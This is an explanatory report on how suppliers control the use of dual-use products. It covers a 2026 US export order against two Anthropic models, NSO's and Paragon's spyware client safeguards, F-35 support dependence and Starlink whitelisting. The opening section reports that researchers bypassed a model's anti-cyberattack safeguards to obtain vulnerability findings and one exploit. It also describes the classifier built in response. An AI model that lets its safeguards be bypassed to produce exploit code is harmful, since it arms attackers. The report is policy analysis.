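On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and the company gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes an official as saying that the administration first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release and failed.

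Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on June 12. BIS uses these letters to tell a particular company that it needs a license for a particular kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department has sent them fairly regularly to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment, about specific customers in China. Anthropic's letter applied worldwide, requiring the company to apply for a license before exporting either model to any destination or to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story. The requirement included deemed exports, so it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

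Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued that day, announced that the company was disabling both models for every customer, including Americans. The company later explained that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available.

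Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick's letter cited a risk of use by military intelligence in China, Russia and other countries of concern. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, said that the bypass could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws. It later found that several less capable models, including some from other companies, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one exploit.

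Those tests are Anthropic's own, and the government has not published the evidence behind its decision. Four members of the House, two from each party, asked for it on June 18 in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They also asked whether other available models had the same capability and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks. He explained that "is informed" letters, unlike license applications, don't need sign-off from other departments (S&P Global, 2026).

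On June 26 Lutnick lifted the license requirement for Mythos for organizations named in an annex to a second letter. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes him as reserving the right to change that list "at any time". The exemption covered foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models. Fable became available again to users worldwide the next day, but Mythos remained limited to approved organizations.

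In between, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request, an older model answers instead. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable new models, quick warnings about serious bypasses, and computing power for government tests.

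### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick relied on two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence in certain countries. Neither power settles whether a foreigner who types a question to a model and reads the answer has received an export.

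Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates three things the government might have been trying to control:

| What is controlled | Who is affected if the model stays on Anthropic's servers | How well export law fits |
|---|---|---|
| The model weights | Foreign employees who can open the files | Best, because the weights are the technology itself |
| Dangerous answers | Foreign users who receive, for example, attack code | Arguable, if the answer is information needed to develop or use a controlled item |
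| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | Doubtful, because remote use of software has not traditionally counted as an export |

The letter covered the models themselves, and the government treated any use of them as a release. Mayer Brown points out that BIS had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export if the provider transferred no technology or source code. The House had also passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, which suggests that many legislators thought BIS lacked power over remote access.

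The government's best reply may be that a foreign laboratory can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, without seeing the weights. In distillation, someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review finds this argument weak, because engineers can also reconstruct source code from object code, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover object code.

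No court decided the question. Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers and, echoing the Bernstein case, that the model and its answers were arguably informational materials that the law protects. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) reports that Legion LegalTech dropped the suit once access returned. The government kept its untested power, and Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't cooperate with its voluntary review of new models.

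On the day Mythos partly returned, OpenAI began releasing its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of vetted partners. It did so at the government's request, although it had received no known export order. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports both restrictions. Some observers suspected that the government had singled Anthropic out because of its quarrel with the Pentagon. Just Security raises this as speculation, and it was hard to confirm or dismiss because the department said nothing about its evidence.

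### Screening users

Anthropic could turn off a model for everyone within hours, but it had no way to turn it off only for foreigners. An internet address shows roughly where a connection comes from, and a payment card shows which country's bank issued it, but neither shows citizenship. The order also covered foreign nationals living in the United States. A business account may serve hundreds of employees whom the developer has never identified. The law firm Greenberg Traurig later advised AI companies to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. For a consumer service, that could mean asking millions of people for passports.

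The government got around this problem for Mythos by approving organizations. An approved company could let staff of any nationality use the model, so Anthropic had to recognize a limited number of customers, and those customers had to control their own employees' access. This resembles an end-use certificate that names an army and leaves it to control which soldiers use the weapons. The approach is practical for a few hundred organizations, but it has the same weakness as the certificate, since the supplier may not know who is using the product.

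The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also chose to screen organizations in November 2026, when it restricted exports of advanced chips to data centers that rent out large amounts of computing to companies based in China. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires data centers and exporters to look into who owns their customers. The license requirement applies to the chips, so BIS doesn't have to treat remote use as an export.

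The solution for Fable was to examine requests. Classifiers can block a dangerous request from anyone, so the developer doesn't need to know the user's nationality. No arms exporter can similarly check each use of a rifle before it fires. Anthropic also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. But a classifier has access only to what the user types and what the model answers, so it may not be able to distinguish an engineer looking for flaws in a program to fix them from a thief looking for the same flaws. Anthropic acknowledged that its stricter classifier would block more harmless coding work.

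### China's list of restricted technologies

China also controls exports of some AI technology. In August 2020 its commerce and science ministries updated their catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a license. The technologies newly requiring a license included methods for recommending content to individual users based on data analysis. The United States was then pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the American business of its video app TikTok, which relies on such methods. ByteDance said it would comply with the new rules, which gave Beijing a say in any sale that included the technology.

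A rule that covers only the transfer of a technology avoids the question that Lutnick's letter raised, because a developer can keep serving foreign users from its own computers without checking their nationality. But once a foreign customer has its own copy of a model, officials will have as much trouble tracking how the model is used as they would with any other copied software.

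## Spyware vendors and their limits on government clients

Spyware vendors sell foreign governments programs that secretly collect messages and other data from phones, and the best-known vendors forbid clients to use them against journalists or political opponents. The largest public record concerns NSO Group, the Israeli company that makes Pegasus. In mid-2021, NSO had 60 customers in 40 countries. About half of the customers were intelligence agencies, and most of the others were police forces.

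### What NSO requires of its clients

NSO Group's *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2021* (2021) describes the company's safeguards. Before a sale, NSO's compliance staff score the buyer's country on human rights, rule of law and corruption. They then rate the proposed deal, considering the type of agency and the number of phones it could monitor at once. A committee of the board can veto the riskiest sales. NSO also keeps a list of more than 55 countries it will not sell to. Between May 2020 and April 2021, it turned down about 15% of potential new Pegasus sales on human rights grounds.

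The contract allows clients to use Pegasus only to prevent and investigate serious crimes and terrorism. Clients promise not to target people for their political opinions, religion or lawful defense of human rights, and to get written approval for surveillance from an independent authority. An attached exhibit defines the crimes, and its definitions override local law if the two materially conflict. A government that classifies insulting the president as terrorism therefore can't rely on its own definition. On paper, these terms are much stricter than an end-use certificate that promises only "national military use".

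After the sale, the client's system records each use in logs that NSO describes as tamper-proof. NSO does not normally see these logs. If someone complains, its staff first consider whether the allegation is technically feasible. They can then demand information from the client, including how it chose a target and how long it used the system. NSO's policy is to immediately suspend a client that refuses. If the investigation confirms misuse, the response can range from retraining the client's staff to ending its access.

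Few arms exporters can disable a product as easily as a spyware vendor can. But the process for doing so usually starts with a complaint, and people whose phones have been secretly hacked rarely know it. Of the 12 reports of misuse that NSO handled in 2020, 11 came from outside whistleblowers, the press or campaign groups. Microsoft also acted after press reports when it withdrew some services from an Israeli military unit in 2025.

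The investigation then depends on the client's cooperation. When Human Rights Watch (2022) asked NSO about the hacking of Lama Fakih, one of the rights organization's employees, NSO replied that it had seen no evidence that its existing customers had targeted her number. Human Rights Watch pointed out that a former customer might have done so, or that NSO might have incomplete information because a customer had not cooperated.

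### Investigations and ended contracts

NSO does sometimes drop clients, according to its own figures. By mid-2021 it had disconnected five since 2016 after investigating misuse, and had ended its dealings with five more over human rights concerns. It estimated the lost revenue at more than $100 million, and said it had rejected over $300 million in sales opportunities. These are substantial numbers for a company with 60 customers.

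Seven of the 12 reports for 2020 went no further because they contained too little information or clearly did not involve NSO's system. NSO began full investigations into the other five. It ended one client's access and imposed new conditions in two cases, and the other two investigations were still open when it published the figures.

TechCrunch's *Critics pan spyware maker NSO's transparency claims* gives later numbers from the company's reports. NSO suspended or terminated six government customers in 2022 and 2023, losing $57 million in revenue. In 2024 it opened three investigations. It cut off one customer, required another to accept human rights training and monitoring, and gave no information about the third. Its report on 2025 contained fewer details.

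NSO doesn't name the clients it drops, so outsiders can't check its claims about them. It also can't tell victims what it found, because its contracts require confidentiality. Amnesty International criticized NSO's 2021 transparency report for ignoring redress for victims and said it read like a sales brochure (*NSO Group's new transparency report is "another missed opportunity"*).

NSO said that allegations of misuse over three years amounted to less than 0.5% of the times clients used Pegasus. This counts only the cases that somebody discovered and reported. In 2019 the messaging service WhatsApp found that Pegasus had been used to target about 1,400 of its users over roughly two weeks. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, helped to identify the targets and found that more than 100 of them, or at least 7%, were human rights defenders, journalists and other members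 of civil society. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, since the 1,400 users were targeted through a single route over a short period, but the 7% comes from a list of targets that neither NSO nor its clients had selected for publication.

### What outsiders found

In July 2021, less than three weeks after NSO released its first transparency report, 17 news organizations began publishing the Pegasus Project. Forbidden Stories, a journalism nonprofit in Paris, coordinated the work, and Amnesty International provided technical help. They had obtained a leaked list of more than 50,000 phone numbers, which they believed NSO's clients had selected as possible targets. It included the numbers of journalists, activists and heads of state.

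NSO denied that this was a list of Pegasus targets, and being on it did not prove that a phone had been attacked. Amnesty's laboratory found stronger evidence when it examined 67 phones whose numbers were on the list. It found traces of a successful or attempted Pegasus infection on 37. The 67 phones belonged to people who agreed to an examination, so the result can't show what share of the 50,000 had been attacked.

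Citizen Lab had been documenting Pegasus abuse since 2016, when it traced an attack on Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights activist in the United Arab Emirates. In January 2022, Citizen Lab and the digital rights group Access Now reported that Pegasus had infected the phones of 35 journalists and activists in El Salvador. This work resembles tracing captured weapons, because investigators get their evidence from the target rather than the buyer. They can often establish that Pegasus was on a phone, but proving which government put it there is harder.

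The US Commerce Department added NSO to its Entity List in November 2021. According to LAist's *What we know about how the U.S. government uses spyware*, the department did so because NSO had supplied spyware that foreign governments used to target officials, journalists, activists and others. The United States thus penalized the vendor for its clients' conduct, although their contracts forbade it.

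Within weeks, someone was also found to have used Pegasus against nine State Department employees, as Schneier recounts in *NSO Group's Pegasus Spyware Used Against US State Department Officials*. NSO said it had no indication that its tools were involved, but that it had canceled access for "the relevant customers" after an inquiry from Reuters. The company evidently had some way to identify those customers. It has long said that Pegasus can't be used on American phone numbers, but the employees were using foreign ones. The block enforced a contract limit in software, and it went by country code rather than by who owned the phone.

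### WhatsApp v. NSO

WhatsApp and its parent company, now Meta, sued NSO in California in October 2019 over attacks on 1,400 WhatsApp users. NSO argued that it shared the legal immunity of the governments it worked for, but the courts rejected this. In December 2024, Judge Phyllis Hamilton ruled that NSO had broken federal and state hacking laws and WhatsApp's terms of service. She also penalized NSO for failing to hand over the source code for Pegasus in a usable form.

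In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and about $167 million in punitive damages. *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million* (Kovacs, 2025) reports that Judge Hamilton found the punitive award excessive that October and cut it to about $4 million. *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit* (Mealey's, 2025) gives the final judgment as $4,447,190, ten times the compensation. That judgment is less than a tenth of the revenue NSO said it had lost by dropping clients in 2022 and 2023.

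The injunction that came with the reduced award was a greater threat to NSO, because it permanently barred the company from targeting WhatsApp and its users. NSO had warned that such an order could "force NSO out of business", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NSO Group appeals order requiring it to stop targeting WhatsApp*. Hamilton refused in December 2025 to suspend the injunction during an appeal. The Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026) notes that NSO is appealing the finding of liability, the damages and the injunction.

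Enforcing the injunction has been difficult. In June 2026, Meta asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt. The Straits Times' *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (2026) reports that WhatsApp had disrupted new attempts, which it connected to NSO, to trick users into opening malicious links. Meta's evidence came from one of its security engineers, who had found 23 new accounts with technical signs that Meta associated with NSO's testing.

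Hamilton rejected the request on October 16. The judge wanted clear and convincing evidence, and thought WhatsApp had taken a "calculated risk" by limiting the detail it gave (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). WhatsApp feared that describing its detection methods would help spyware companies avoid them. Apple had dropped its lawsuit against NSO in 2024 for a similar reason.

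The ruling shows that a company can detect spyware well enough to block it and still be unable to prove in open court who was responsible. It doesn't establish that NSO obeyed the injunction. Access Now's Natalia Krapiva said that requiring such disclosures would lead to "complete impunity for the spyware industry", but a judge can hardly punish a company based on methods that its lawyers can't examine.

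### Who operated Pegasus

NSO Group's 2021 report states that the company "does not operate Pegasus" and "has no visibility into its usage". Its *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2023* says that the company has no real-time visibility into or influence over whom its clients investigate. These claims are central to NSO's defense, since a supplier that only hands over a tool is less responsible for what follows than one that helps use it.

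Evidence from the WhatsApp case showed that NSO's Pegasus was closer to a continuing service than to a delivered weapon. In sworn testimony, NSO employees described a system in which the client entered a phone number and the software carried out the remaining steps. NSO, not the client, decided whether an attack would go through WhatsApp. The company also had to keep finding new ways into phones as manufacturers and app makers fixed the old ones.

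This evidence doesn't show that NSO's employees read the stolen messages or knew the targets' names. The company says that only clients operate the system and see the intelligence it collects. A vendor could run most of the system and still not know the purpose of a particular attack. A phone number doesn't show whether its owner is a drug trafficker or a reporter, and an agency spying on a reporter can call him a suspect.

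But the evidence makes NSO's lack of visibility look more like a choice. NSO designs the logs, maintains the software and can disconnect a client, so it could presumably also require regular outside audits of the logs, without waiting for a complaint. NSO says it doesn't see more because intelligence agencies insist on secrecy. That is plausible, but it also means that not knowing whom clients target helps NSO sell Pegasus. In its 2021 report, NSO compared its limited view to that of the defense industry, but a rifle maker has no such logs to ask for.

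### Paragon and the Italian contract

Paragon Solutions, an Israeli company founded in 2019, sells Graphite, spyware that reportedly gives access to the messaging apps on a phone rather than complete control of the device. According to Deibert, in *Paragon's Spyware*, the company tried to distinguish itself from firms like NSO. It said that it sold mainly to the United States and its allies, and that its terms explicitly banned the illicit targeting of journalists and other civil society figures. The Financial Times reported in *Cyberweapon manufacturers plot to stay on the right side of US* that Paragon had also sought guidance from American advisers before approaching any customers.

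On January 31, 2025, WhatsApp warned about 90 users in some two dozen countries that someone had targeted them with Paragon's spyware. One was Francesco Cancellato, the editor of the Italian news site Fanpage. Others worked with Mediterranea Saving Humans, a charity that rescues migrants at sea and had criticized Italy's government. Within days, newspapers were reporting that Paragon had dropped Italy as a client, but the Italian government and the company never agreed on what had happened:

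| Date (2025) | Who gave the account | What happened to the contract |
|---|---|---|
| February 6 | The Guardian, citing a person familiar with the matter | Paragon ended it |
| February 12 | Luca Ciriani, an Italian minister | It was still in place |
| Later in February | The Italian government | It was suspended |
| June | COPASIR, the parliamentary committee that oversees Italian intelligence | The intelligence agencies suspended it, then decided to end it |
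| June | Paragon | Paragon ended its Italian contracts because the authorities refused a check |

The first two accounts come from ANSA's *Casarini says will file complaint on Paragon case* (2025) and *Govt has already provided all Paragon declassified info* (2025), and the two from June come from Il Sole 24 Ore's *What is the Paragon case and what is happening*. Paragon said it had offered the government and parliament a way to find out whether anyone had used its system against Cancellato in breach of Italian law and the contract. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Paragon, contract with Italy terminated over cancelled case* confirms that Italian intelligence did not take up a proposal to check the system's logs. Italian officials reportedly objected on national security grounds to giving a foreign company such access.

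Both sides may have wanted to end the contract, and each may now prefer to say it acted first. Paragon had a commercial reason to be seen enforcing its terms, because its restraint was part of its sales pitch in Washington. The Italian government had a reason not to look punished by a supplier. ARY News reports that it was unclear when the contract ended, so the order of events is hard to establish.

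COPASIR found no evidence that Italy's two intelligence agencies had targeted Cancellato, according to TechCrunch's *Paragon says it canceled contracts with Italy*. It did find that they had used Graphite on people from the rescue charity, but judged this lawful because the agencies had authorization and were investigating illegal immigration. Paragon's ban covered only "illicit" targeting, so a client could comply by getting approval under its own law. An arms buyer can similarly argue that its use was permitted when its contract allows "legitimate self-defense".

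Osservatorio Nessuno's *Italy's intelligence oversight committee COPASIR report on Graphite spyware raises more questions* (2025) questions how far COPASIR could trust the records it saw. The committee put a lot of weight on the traceability of actions in Graphite, and Osservatorio Nessuno asks whether the committee relied on what a graphical interface displayed. An independent examination of the underlying logs would have been more convincing.

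In June 2025 Citizen Lab reported forensic evidence of Graphite on the phones of two more journalists, one of them Cancellato's colleague Ciro Pellegrino. *Prominent Italian businessman also among the targets of Paragon spyware* (Angius, 2025) found that WhatsApp's January warning had also gone to Francesco Gaetano Caltagirone, who was then involved in a major banking deal. Nobody has publicly established who targeted him.

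The end of the contract presumably stopped Italy's agencies from using Graphite on new targets. But it did not reveal who had spied on Cancellato, and it left Paragon with even less leverage to get the logs. *Predator, Pegasus and Graphite* (Paganini, November 2026) found that spyware victims in Europe still faced years of litigation and had few answers, because governments treat surveillance as a matter of national security.

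### Paragon's American business

The United States was the customer Paragon most wanted. In 2022 the New York Times reported that the Drug Enforcement Administration had used Graphite. In 2024 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a $2 million contract with the company. The Biden administration quickly paused the contract to check whether it complied with a 2023 executive order, which barred agencies from buying spyware that posed security risks or that foreign governments might misuse.

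By the time the Trump administration lifted the pause in August 2025, the American private equity firm AE Industrial Partners had bought Paragon and merged it with the US cybersecurity company REDLattice. Citizen Lab's *Virtue or Vice?* (2025) lists a former senior CIA executive and a former Army chief of staff on the board of a company linked to REDLattice.

A procurement notice shows that ICE closed out its contract with Paragon in January 2026. In April the agency's acting director, Todd Lyons, confirmed that he had approved its investigators' use of spyware but did not name the product. The Department of Homeland Security said it had not signed another contract with Paragon. As LAist notes, that statement doesn't rule out access through Paragon's new owner or a reseller. In July the senior Democrat on the Senate's homeland security committee was still asking why ICE had bought the software,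 according to CBS News' *Sen. Gary Peters wants ICE to explain why it bought spyware*.

It is therefore unclear whether ICE ever used Graphite, and on whom. It is also unclear how Paragon would respond if an American agency broke its terms. Smalley (2026), in *Controversial spyware firm Paragon to go public by end of year*, reports that Paragon and REDLattice together earned $267 million in the year to June 2026, and that REDLattice plans to list on the Nasdaq around the end of the year. Dropping Italy helped protect Paragon's standing with the US government, which Paragon would put at risk by dropping a US agency.

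NSO wants American business too. It told the court in the WhatsApp case that it was foreseeable that an American agency would use Pegasus, and it has spent nearly $8 million on lobbying in the United States since 2020. In late 2025 it announced that American investors had acquired it, and it appointed David Friedman, President Trump's former ambassador to Israel, as chairman. NSO was still on the Entity List in June 2026.

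### How states control the trade

NSO needs a license from Israel's defense ministry to export Pegasus, and it says the ministry has denied its applications "in quite a few cases". After the Pegasus Project, Israeli newspapers reported that the ministry had cut the number of countries eligible to buy Israeli cyber tools from 102 to 37. In December 2021 the ministry also tightened the declaration that foreign buyers must sign. Buyers now promise to use the tools only against terrorism and serious crime, and under the declaration's terms, expressing an opinion or criticism counts as neither. The declaration is an end-use certificate for spyware, and Israel depends on the buyer's honesty as much as any arms exporter does.

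The Wassenaar Arrangement added "intrusion software" to its dual-use list in December 2013. The entry covers systems that create, deliver or control such software, but not the software on a victim's phone. Otherwise, a victim who carried an infected phone across a border might have counted as an exporter. When the United States proposed rules to apply the entry in 2015, security researchers objected that they would need licenses to share information about software vulnerabilities with colleagues abroad. The US government withdrew the proposal and negotiated changes to the entry. In 2017, members exempted vulnerability disclosure and responses to cyberattacks, and US rules took effect in March 2022. Israel is not a member of the Arrangement but follows its control lists.

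The European Union's 2021 dual-use regulation added a catch-all control for surveillance technology. The control applies if an exporter's government warns that an item may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. An exporter that discovers such a risk through its own checks must tell the authorities. NSO has exported products from Bulgaria and Cyprus as well as Israel, so the regulation can apply to some of its sales. But it governs exports from the EU, so it did not limit how Italy's own agencies used Graphite.

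Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to bring governments, companies and researchers together on commercial hacking tools. In April 2025 more than 20 governments backed a voluntary code of practice for regulating both the trade and their own use of such tools. Israel did not sign it.

These measures focus on the decision to sell, as most arms export controls do. SIPRI researchers concluded in November 2025 that export controls can reduce the misuse of dual-use technology, but that states should also require companies to examine human rights risks themselves. The United States had gone furthest in punishing vendors but has partly reversed this policy. In December 2025, the Treasury lifted sanctions on three people connected with Intellexa, the maker of the Predator spyware. Two months later, a Greek court convicted one of them over abuses in Greece.

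The market has grown. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre estimated in 2026 that about 100 countries had access to spyware and similar tools. Many sales go through brokers and resellers, and the Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* (2026) identifies their opacity as a gap in current policy. A vendor that sells through a reseller may not know which agency will use its product, and if it doesn't know, it can't vet the agency or ask for its logs.

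## Spare parts, data and remote shutdown as supplier leverage

A spyware vendor can disconnect a client because its product soon stops working without the vendor's support. Many modern weapons also depend on their supplier, though most keep working longer without support. An air force that buys a fighter jet will need parts, repairs, software and ammunition for decades, and the supplier can withhold any of these long after the sale.

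### How quickly a cutoff hurts

The effect of a cutoff depends mostly on what the buyer can store. The times in this table are rough estimates for a country with no other supplier.

| What the buyer needs | What happens when the supplier stops | How soon it hurts |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite communications | Terminals lose their connection | Minutes |
| Intelligence and satellite imagery | The buyer keeps its old pictures but can't see what has moved | Hours to days |
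| Munitions | The buyer fights from its stocks | Weeks in heavy fighting, years in peacetime |
| Mission data | Aircraft fly with outdated information about enemy defenses | Weeks to months in a war |
| Spare parts | Mechanics use up their stocks, then strip some aircraft to keep others flying | Months |
| Depot repair | Broken components pile up | Months to years |
| Software updates | Faults remain, and the buyer can't add new weapons | Months to years |

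A buyer worried about a cutoff can stockpile missiles and tires, but not next week's satellite pictures. Stockpiles slow the effect of a cutoff, which gives both sides time to negotiate and the buyer time to look for another source. Cutting off data works faster and can stop an operation that is already under way.

### The F-35 and the "kill switch"

In March 2025, after the United States suspended military aid and intelligence for Ukraine, several European news outlets asked whether it could also disable its allies' F-35 fighters remotely. The Pentagon office that runs the F-35 program replied on March 18 that "there is no kill switch" (Lockheed Martin, *There Is No Kill Switch*). Belgium's chief of defense said he had no indication that the jets could be disabled remotely. The Swiss defense department said Switzerland did not need anyone's consent to use its weapons in its own defense.

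TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* also found no evidence of a kill switch, but argues that the United States doesn't need one because it could stop supporting the jets.

**Parts and repairs** are one reason. The manufacturers, Lockheed Martin and Pratt & Whitney, keep important data rights and limit the repairs operators can do themselves. They seal many electronic components to comply with export controls, so operators must send these to designated facilities. Smuggling in replacements would be extremely difficult, and maintaining the jet's radar-evading skin requires special equipment.

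The shared pool of F-35 spare parts already works badly, even for operators with full access. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) found that American F-35s could perform at least one of their missions only 44% of the time in fiscal 2025, down from 67% in 2021. The program office blamed a lack of parts and slow repairs, among other things. An ally that lost access would probably do worse. The shortages could also make a supplier's pressure easy to deny, because a country whose parts arrive late may be unable to tell a deliberate delay from an ordinary backlog.

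**Data** is the other reason. Before a mission, a computer network called ALIS, which is gradually being replaced by ODIN, loads the jet with mission data files that describe enemy radars and other threats. The jet uses these files to identify targets and plot the route on which it is hardest to detect. Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Denies the F-35 Has a Kill Switch* quotes the analyst Bill Sweetman, who calls the file the jet's "electronic battle manual". An F-35 with an old file can still take off, but its pilot is more likely to be shot down.

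An American military unit programs and tests these files for most foreign operators, who pay for the work. US policy bars those countries from running independent tests outside the continental United States. According to Sweetman, Britain asked for its own programming laboratory, but the United States refused in 2009.

Israel is the exception because it negotiated the right to operate its F-35s outside the ALIS network, install its own software and do its own heavy maintenance. It still needs parts from abroad, but Israel, whose use of the F-35 has led to lawsuits in Britain, is the buyer best prepared for a cutoff.

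The United States has expelled one country, Turkey, from the F-35 program. It did so in 2019, with support from other members, because Turkey had bought Russian S-400 air defense missiles. It also blocked delivery of jets that Turkey had already paid for. Washington feared that the S-400's radars would help Russia learn to detect the F-35, so the dispute was about protecting the jet's secrets rather than how Turkey would use it. Turkey kept the missiles and went on developing its own stealth fighter, the Kaan, which first flew in 2024.

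### Iran's F-14s

Iran's F-14 fighters show how long a determined buyer can keep older equipment in use after the supplier cuts off spare parts. Iran received 79 of the American aircraft before its 1979 revolution. In November 1979, after militants seized the US embassy in Tehran, President Carter stopped shipments of military spare parts. But Iran flew F-14s throughout its 1980–1988 war with Iraq and still had some in service in the 2020s.

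Iranian mechanics stripped some jets to repair others, and Iranian factories learned to make some of the parts. Smugglers supplied others, including some from the Pentagon's sales of surplus equipment. The US Navy retired its last F-14s in 2006. The Pentagon stopped selling F-14 parts the following year, and Congress then banned such sales. The United States had also broken its own embargo in 1985 and 1986, when the Reagan administration secretly sold Iran anti-tank missiles and parts for air defense missiles.

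The cutoff left Iran able to fly only part of its fleet at any one time. But it gave the United States no say in how Iran used the jets that still flew, and after 1979 the United States had no support left to withdraw. A supplier that stops everything at once has little left to threaten the buyer with. An F-35 operator would probably hold out for a much shorter time than Iran did, because it would lose mission data as well as parts.

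### The March 2025 pause in intelligence and imagery

A supplier can cut off services much faster than it can ground a fleet of jets. In early March 2025, days after President Trump and Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky argued publicly at the White House, the United States paused military aid to Ukraine. CIA director John Ratcliffe then confirmed that the United States had also suspended intelligence sharing, according to Arab News.

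On Thursday, March 6, Ukraine also lost its accounts on an American government portal that supplies commercial satellite pictures to more than 55 partner countries (Seyler 2025, ABC News). Breaking Defense's *NGA suspends Ukraine’s access to commercial satellite imagery* (2025) quotes both Maxar, the company that hosts the portal, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs it, as saying that the government had made the decision. At first it had looked as if Maxar had cut Ukraine off, because it hosts the portal. Maxar did not change its other contracts, and Ukraine could still buy pictures directly from commercial companies.

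*Vital Maxar satellite imagery restores critical access to Ukraine* (Euromaidan Press, 2025) reports that users began regaining access on March 12, a day after talks between Ukraine and the United States ended the restrictions on aid. The pause had lasted less than a week. The American government wanted Ukraine to negotiate and had not accused it of misusing the images.

### Starlink over Ukraine

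Elon Musk's company SpaceX runs Starlink, a satellite internet service that Ukraine's forces use to control drones, direct artillery and connect command posts. *Tethered to Starlink* (Kuragina, 2026) reports that Ukraine had around 200,000 terminals by late 2025, of which only about half had come through official channels.

In the early cases, the company seems to have made the decisions. Semafor's *Musk reportedly limited Ukraine’s Starlink access during 2022 counteroffensive* (2025) summarizes a Reuters investigation that found Musk ordered staff to cut coverage over part of Ukraine in September 2022. Surveillance drones lost their connection, and artillery units lost a system they used for aiming. SpaceX disputed the report, according to Particle.news' *New Reports Reveal Musk Ordered Starlink Blackout During Ukraine Counteroffensive*. The Reuters story, reprinted in The Asian Age (2025),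 distinguishes this incident, in the Kherson region, from an earlier account that Musk had disabled coverage around Crimea the same month. Musk said coverage around Crimea had never been on, and that he had refused a request to extend it.

In February 2023, SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company was restricting the use of Starlink to control attack drones. The supplier's restriction did not end that use. SpaceX also provides Starshield, a military version of Starlink, under government contracts, mainly with the Pentagon. By the end of 2024, the Pentagon had arranged Starshield access for about 3,000 terminals in Ukraine. Ukrainian drones could therefore keep using SpaceX's satellites through a service that the American government paid for.

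### Blocking Russian terminals

Russian troops were using Starlink too, with terminals that intermediaries had imported through other countries. In late 2025 they began mounting terminals on attack drones that could hit targets up to 80 kilometers behind the front.

SpaceX could not easily tell a Russian terminal from one that a Ukrainian volunteer had bought abroad. The solution was a whitelist of approved terminals, with every other terminal in Ukraine switched off. *Countering russian drones*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, explains that the Ukrainian cabinet adopted the rule and the ministry carried it out with SpaceX. Military users registered through the army's systems, while civilians had to show identity documents at a service center. The whitelist took effect on February 5, 2026, according to DroneXL (2026). SpaceX also made terminals shut down above 90 kilometers per hour to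 make them of little use on a drone.

DroneXL reported that Russian command had collapsed in several sectors. bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026) cites a source in Ukraine's General Staff who claimed only that Russian attacks had decreased in some areas. Kolomychenko (2026), in *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia’s Military?*, expected inconvenience and inefficiency rather than collapse, because Russian units still had radios and fiber-optic cables. The Russians also looked for ways around the block, including recruiting Ukrainians to register terminals for them. Such a registration hides the real user, as does a genuine end-use certificate that names a false one.

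The whitelist is still one of the clearest successes for a supplier trying to control who uses its product. SpaceX could switch off any terminal, and Ukraine could identify its own users. But the measure also left Ukraine's faster drones dependent on Starshield, a service that someone in the United States could restrict. Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026) reports that Ukrainian terminals kept working while moving fast because they had access to Starshield.

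### The Starshield limits of October 2026

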